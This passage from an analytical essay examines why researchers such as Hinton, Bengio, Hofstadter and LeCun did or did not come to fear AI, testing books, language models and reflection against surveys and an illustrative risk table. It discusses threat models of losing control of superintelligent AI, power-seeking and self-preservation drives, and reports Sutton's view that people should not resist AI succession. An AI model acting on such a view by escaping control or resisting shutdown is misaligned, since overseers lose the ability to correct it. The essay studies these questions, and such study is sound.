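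LeCun would reject the last of Sutton's four steps. Bostrom could accept all four and still object, because a forecast that people will lose power doesn't give them a reason to welcome it. Better evidence about language models won't settle this dispute, since the two sides disagree about what people should be willing to lose.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland developed some of the networks that made deep learning work, also expected an intelligence explosion within a few decades. When asked about AI risk on Reddit, he called Russell's concerns reasonable and described his own design for a self-improving program, the Gödel machine. It rewrites its code only when it can prove that the new version better achieves its original goal, so its makers have one chance, at the beginning, to give it the right goal. But he acknowledged that other people would build such machines with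 other goals, that the machines would compete, and that the goals best suited to the physical universe would survive.

In May 2023, though, he told the Guardian that nobody could stop the rise of AI and that people shouldn't fear it, because nearly all research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. Most researchers' good intentions don't solve the problem he had raised, in which machines built by the rest do the damage.

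Rodney Brooks is the clearest example of someone who hasn't changed his mind. He has always objected to the timeline. In a 2014 essay he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", and he later gave Ford 2200 as his date for human-level AI. After GPT-4 came out, he told IEEE Spectrum that people should calm down. He said language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what it should be.

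Some researchers who signed the 2023 statement alongside Hinton, such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had been worried all along. Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He wrote this six years before *Superintelligence* was published. In a later interview he predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

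| Researcher | Early statement | Later statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni | 2014–2016: AI has no will of its own, and superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | 2023–2026: progress was faster than anyone expected; AI is still a tool; companies can't regulate themselves | Partly moved, on speed |
| Eric Horvitz | 2015: people will not lose control of AI | 2023: signed the statement on extinction | Partly moved at most |
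| Richard Sutton | 2015: superintelligence will not be under human control | 2023: people should not resist the succession | Unmoved, and never denied the premise |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | By 2015: an intelligence explosion within decades; Russell's concerns are reasonable | 2023: nobody can stop AI, and people shouldn't fear it | Unmoved, but sounds calmer |
| Rodney Brooks | 2014: no need to worry for a few hundred years | 2023: calm down about GPT-4 | Unmoved |

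None of the five has changed position as clearly as Hinton or Bengio did. They have unusually full public records, so they are not a representative sample of the field, and a search for public statements would miss a researcher who changed his or her mind quietly. But if ChatGPT had been enough to convert anyone who understood the technology, at least one or two of the five should have clearly changed their minds.

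### Douglas Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter's public change of mind is the one that most resembles Hinton's, though he comes from outside deep learning. He is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which he argued that minds arise from loops in which a system represents itself. He spent his career on programs that make analogies and was dismissive of neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. In 2018 he wrote an essay arguing that Google's translation program was shallow. In June 2022 he reported that GPT-3 gave solemn answers to nonsensical questions.

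A year later he said on a podcast that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always accepted that machines could in principle match people, but had thought it so far off that he didn't worry. Now he expected them to surpass humanity soon, perhaps by as much as people surpass cockroaches, and he thought about it every day.

Hofstadter had been frightened much earlier. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, who argued alongside LeCun in the Munk Debate, opens her 2019 book on AI with a 2014 meeting at Google where Hofstadter told a roomful of puzzled engineers that he was terrified. A program had composed music in the style of Chopin well enough to fool professional musicians. He was afraid that something as deep as Chopin's mind would turn out to be easy to copy, not that machines would turn on people.

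Like Hinton, he had believed for years that success would be terrible, and in 2023 he stopped believing it was far away. His case is useful because he had no career or business stake in neural networks and had every reason to keep belittling them. GPT-4 also counted against his theory. It produces each word by passing information through its layers in only one direction, without the loops he had considered essential to thought, and he admitted that he would never have expected anything like thinking to come out of it.

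## Books, language models or personal reflection: testing the three explanations

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all announced a change of mind within a few months of one another in 2023, so the changes may have had a common cause. The usual explanations are the books, the language models and personal reflection. Each leads to different expectations, some of which can be checked against the record.

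If books caused the change, people should have changed their minds soon after reading one, and those who knew the argument best should have ended up the most worried. If language models caused it, people should have changed their minds after the models were released, and nearly everyone who used them should have done so. If personal reflection caused it, people's conduct should have changed while the evidence available to them stayed the same.

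### The risk calculation

The risk that people lose control of a superintelligent machine within 20 years equals the chance that one exists by then, multiplied by the chance that people lose control of it if it does. A new language model mainly changes a researcher's estimate of the first chance, while a book like Russell's mainly changes the estimate of the second. The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from the researchers.

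| What happens | Chance of superintelligence within 20 years | Chance of losing control if it comes | Risk within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| A new model only | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| A book only | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The model alone makes the risk five times as high, even though the person's opinion about control hasn't changed. The book alone raises it less. Even a book that proved control impossible could raise the risk only to 10%, because there would still be a 90% chance that no such machine exists by then.

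The model alone raises a person's estimate of the risk by 8 percentage points and the book alone raises it by 3, but together they raise it by 23. Someone who reads the book before the model comes out will raise their estimate by 3 points and then by 20, and will probably say that the model changed their mind. Someone who sees the model first will raise it by 8 points, then by 15 after reading the book, and may well credit the book, even though both people end up with the same beliefs for the same reasons.

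Hinton fits the row in which only the chance of arrival changes, since he already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine. Bengio fits the last row, and his view of control changed first. Etzioni changed his view of the speed of progress but hardly changed his view of control. For someone like LeCun, who thinks losing control is very unlikely, a new model makes little difference to the estimated risk. If the chance of losing control is one in 1,000, raising the chance of arrival from 10% to 50% takes the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, still small enough to ignore in most areas of life. Ng's estimate may even have fallen as his timeline shortened, because by 2023 he had come to doubt the danger itself. Sutton doesn't fit the table because he disagrees about how bad losing control would be.

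Few people state the two chances separately. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, splits the risk into four components, but has to fill them in with rough guesses based on experts' totals. Those totals range from 0% for LeCun to about 50% for Hinton and nearly 100% for the most pessimistic. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard way to calculate such a figure, and each person's number combines their views on timelines, how hard control is and how well governments will cope. So the totals alone don't show what LeCun and Hinton disagree about.

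Language models deserve somewhat more credit than the table gives them. If superintelligence comes sooner, researchers have less time to work out how to control it, so a shorter timeline should also raise the chance of losing control.

### Did the change follow reading?

By 2023 all of these researchers had encountered the argument, so exposure to it can't explain why only some of them changed their minds. LeCun had debated it with Russell, and Ng had sought out people who could explain it. Hinton didn't credit any book, and Bengio changed his mind more than three years after reading one.

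Less famous researchers don't seem to respond strongly to reading either. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked about 28 researchers to go through eight short texts and talks, about three and a half hours of material. They chose the researchers at random from people who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. Each researcher rated every item on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

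The researchers' favourite was "More Is Different for AI", a set of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A short essay by Russell ranked in the middle, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, the item closest to Bostrom's argument, came last. In their comments, the researchers said they wanted empirical evidence and to hear from people in their own field. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

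This may partly explain why Russell's book affected Bengio and Bostrom's apparently didn't. But people can like a text without being persuaded by it, and Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention the control problem and make no explicit claim about existential risk, and guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before. Another suspected that the researchers were partly rating the standing of the authors, whose names they could see. Gates had also written one of the eight items, and the participants probably knew this.

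Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing persuasion. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a major machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short passage chosen at random from four. One was the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used. Two were other warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

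People became very slightly more concerned, but the differences were too small to tell from chance. They found Russell's essay the most convincing, but it didn't measurably change their level of concern. Because Field assigned the passages at random, a clear difference would have been good evidence that a text can change minds, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that texts can't. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each passage, so he could have detected only a large effect. A book takes many hours to read, and Bengio's case suggests that its effect may take years to show.

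Longer exposure to the arguments did shift people's views in March 2026, when Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, followed by about 50 minutes of moderated conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to 70%.

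The median overstates how persuasive the event was, because people chose from seven ranges and a small shift in answers could move the median from one range to the next. The average rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, on people who had chosen to attend it, with no comparison group.

Of the 15 audience members who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people is a very small group, and they may not have been experts in AI. But the pattern makes sense, since an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. Kestin, who moderated, also suggested that experts could better appreciate the counterarguments he raised, such as the idea that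 models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier systems would have.

By 2023, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were far from newcomers. If hearing the argument was going to change their views on control, it probably would have done so years earlier, as it did with Bengio.

### Familiarity and concern

People who know the argument best tend to be more worried, as they must be if the book explanation is right. In Field's sample, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of the sample said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

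Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true of many conference authors, but not of LeCun, who said he understood instrumental convergence and rejected it anyway. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

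Worry about AI could also lead people to read more about it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so a few people could account for much of the correlation.

### Did the change follow the models?

The timing fits the language-model explanation much better. Hinton dates the start of his worry to PaLM in 2022, Bengio to the months after ChatGPT and Hofstadter to around the time of GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the best evidence that the change went beyond a few famous people. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those contacted.

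The survey's respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than human-level AI. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey, conducted fourteen months earlier. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

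Dates like these depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of the people to name the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely it was within given numbers of years. The first version put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, so the wording made a bigger difference than ChatGPT did. But the 2022 survey had mixed the two versions in the same way, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. The surveys also reached different people each time, so they show that opinion in the field shifted but can't show which researchers changed their minds.

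Researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise when their forecast dates changed. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, their median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. When the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10% in both years. On a broader question about the long-run effects of such machines, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

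That result makes sense because these questions had no deadline. Someone who thinks that machines will eventually surpass people, with a 5% chance of disaster when they do, will give the same answer whether they expect this in 2060 or 2047. The answers mostly reflected how likely researchers thought a loss of control was, and the new models had not changed that estimate. ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore seem to have affected the typical researcher, who already thought the danger was low, as in the row of the table where only the chance of arrival changes.

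The same result suggests that the researchers were responding to the new models rather than following famous colleagues. By October 2023 they had seen the models, but they had also seen Hinton leave Google and hundreds of colleagues sign a statement about extinction. If they had been following the famous names, one would expect their estimates of extinction risk to have risen, since that was the warning, but their predicted dates moved instead.

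Opinion may have shifted further since. Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the results can't measure how much opinion has changed, but they suggest that calls for a slowdown have become more common among researchers as models have gone from answering questions to acting on their own.

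### Why GPT-3 didn't change their minds

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It was far better with language than any earlier model, mostly because OpenAI had made an existing design much bigger. If language models were enough to change these researchers' minds, some of the reversals should have happened then.

GPT-3 changed few researchers' minds partly because few people used it. OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT for free. But Hinton and Bengio could surely have got access if they had wanted it, and the field had two years to learn about GPT-3 before the 2022 survey, which found almost no change in researchers' views.

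A better explanation is that researchers didn't regard progress in language as progress towards general intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) followed up in 2019, the year before GPT-3, with people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet researchers in the 2019 survey thought a machine would probably write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while those in 2016 had said 2059.

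In 2023 the pattern was reversed. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 specific tasks with those from the year before. On average, the forecast dates had moved only one year earlier, and eleven had moved later, but the date for AI doing every task had moved 13 years earlier. The researchers seem to have changed their minds about whether existing methods could lead to general intelligence, rather than just judging each task to be closer than before.

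GPT-3 was also easy for them to dismiss because anyone could find its failures, such as the serious answers to nonsense questions that Hofstadter reported. The people who later changed their minds each had a test that it didn't pass. Hinton's was explaining a joke, and Bengio's was deliberate reasoning.

One impressive model also doesn't show that the method will keep producing better ones. Bengio drew his conclusion from how much GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT. A few people made a similar comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2020, but neither model reasoned well enough to make an expert on reasoning worry about his own estimates.

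### Why the same models left others unmoved

LeCun, Ng, Etzioni and Brooks saw the same evidence as Hinton and Bengio. Bengio compares this kind of disagreement to that between neural networks. Networks that learn from the same data may agree about everything in it and still disagree strongly about cases unlike any in the data. Superintelligence is unlike anything anyone has seen, so people who accept the same facts about GPT-4 can still reach very different conclusions about superintelligence.

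LeCun already thought that people overrated language, and many others seem to have agreed with him that existing methods are missing something. In Field's survey, only 27% of respondents thought these methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists.

Field also found that certain opinions tended to go together. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always switch the machines off. Those who thought advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who see AI as a tool, as Etzioni does, see a better model as a better tool, and its improvement gives them no reason to think it will resist its owners.

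The typical researcher in 2023 was somewhere between the two groups. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. About 82% of researchers thought it likely or very likely that these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. But acting to gain power was the only trait that the median researcher considered less likely than not. Most expected very capable machines that would surprise people, but doubted that instrumental convergence would lead those machines to seek power. Fluent conversation could not settle that doubt, because a chatbot that only answers questions has little opportunity to seek power.

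### Did conduct change while the evidence stayed the same?

Reflection is the hardest of the three explanations to check, because nobody else can observe it. The clearest evidence would be a researcher who stopped work or began to warn people when nothing new had happened in AI. None of the cases here is like that. Bengio signed his first letter the month GPT-4 came out. Hinton left Google after a year of unsettling models, and he was also old enough to retire.

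Both Hinton and Bengio are examples of the opposite case, since each held an alarming belief for years and did nothing about it.

This is also common among ordinary researchers. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both. The two views don't necessarily conflict, since less capable AI could also cause a catastrophe, but it is easy to keep holding both. Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument for their respondents, and 54% called the problem he described very important or one of the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Bengio held a similar view in 2019.

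Something besides belief must determine whether a researcher acts, and part of it can reasonably be called reflection. In his 2023 essay, Bengio says it had never before occurred to him to ask whether some knowledge might be too dangerous to share. He could have asked this without a language model, since physicists had been asking it since the 1930s and he had helped to lead work on a declaration about responsible AI in 2017 and 2018. This is the best sign in his account that reflection had some effect of its own, although he asked the question only after ChatGPT had alarmed him.

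Reflection can also lead away from alarm. Bengio writes that on some days he wishes he could brush aside his thoughts about the risks. A researcher who thought just as hard about family and career might find good reasons to carry on, so reflection doesn't explain why Bengio became alarmed and LeCun didn't.

Grace and colleagues asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median 9% chance of extinction, and those who had thought about it little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. Their paper also reports a much larger gap on the question about long-run effects, where 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. But elsewhere it gives the median for people who had thought more as 5%. These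 two figures can't both be right, so the smaller gap, between 9% and 5%, is safer to use.

### The indirect route

The three explanations are more complementary than competing. A person can accept the argument about control but treat it as a problem for later generations, until a new model makes superintelligence seem closer and the problem urgent. Bengio described his own change in almost these terms. In the illustrative table, the book seems to have little effect at first, but it more than doubles the effect of the later model.

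If this explanation is right, the models of 2022 and 2023 should have alarmed people who already believed that superintelligence would be hard to control, but not others. Hinton and Bengio already believed this and became alarmed. LeCun, Etzioni and Ng did not believe it, though Ng's early remarks allowed for the possibility, and they stayed calm. All five cases fit the explanation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who proposes the explanation already knows how the cases turned out.

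Sutton is a partial exception, because he expected superintelligent machines to escape human control but wasn't alarmed. So to believe in the danger, a researcher must also think this outcome would be bad.

Hofstadter became as frightened as anyone, but he feared that human minds might be easy to copy and surpass. His case suggests that a person needs some earlier belief that success in AI would be terrible, though not necessarily Bostrom's. Hinton's belief about control doesn't seem to have come from a book either, and Shane Legg was worried before any of the popular books appeared.

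Bengio is therefore the only person here for whom there is good evidence that the belief came from a book, and even he had heard the argument before he read it. *Superintelligence* may have had more influence by making the subject famous. It helped to put Bostrom in the same room as Hinton and to bring the question to prominent AI researchers, and Tegmark's conferences brought Russell's ideas to Bengio. This kind of influence is hard to trace because people rarely remember why a subject came up.

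A proper test would require following the same researchers for years, asking each of them separately how soon superintelligence might come and how likely people were to lose control of it, and recording what they had read before each major release. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), could do some of this because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. But its first results date from 2025, so it has no record of what they thought before ChatGPT. The review also warns that surveys of AI experts may attract people who are optimistic about the field, and that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it hasn't happened yet.

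### What the researchers' own explanations are worth

Most of what is known about why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds comes from their own accounts. People reconstruct their earlier opinions when they explain a change of mind, and a reporter who asks "What changed?" invites them to name one thing. As the table shows, the most recent influence will tend to look like the cause, even if it mattered only because of an earlier one.

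Old interviews show that Hinton remembered the change in his timelines as slightly smaller than it was, and Bengio remembered his as larger. Neither error is serious, and together they don't suggest a shared bias, but they are a reason to rely on records of what people said at the time, when available.

The omissions in Bengio's accounts are harder to check. The accounts differ in what they include and emphasise, but that doesn't mean he is being dishonest. He was asked different questions on different occasions, and a long change of mind has more causes than anyone can list in an interview.

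The two famous cases also aren't independent, because Hinton influenced Bengio, and Sutskever may have influenced Hinton. Researchers who know each other tend to change their minds together, so these two reversals are weaker evidence about the models than two reversals among strangers would be.

Famous researchers also aren't necessarily good judges of what their colleagues think. In the Obsolete interview, Bengio guessed that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had grown from 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He laughed as he said it, so he probably didn't mean it as a measurement. In a survey by Grace and colleagues that same autumn, 1,113 respondents, or about 40%, said they had thought a lot or a great deal about the effects of machines smarter than humans. People who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply, but that is unlikely to explain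 the whole gap between 5% and 40%.

Some researchers may also have been worried for years and only said so once they were free to, which would make their reversal partly an illusion. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, public statements by people at the companies understate how worried they are, and anyone comparing them over time will sometimes mistake new candour for a new belief.

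But people can also speak out without leaving. Several people who still worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI joined in after Coxon's post. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow down. Some signatories may have found it easier to sign because so many colleagues did, and saying such things was probably harder in early 2023.

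Freedom to speak explains little about the main cases. Leaving Google let Hinton speak more bluntly and gave him a larger audience, but he had already voiced doubts about control while he worked there. He changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive, and he had not been hiding a short timeline before that. Bengio was a university professor throughout, so he had no company to leave. LeCun left Meta and continued to say what he had said there.
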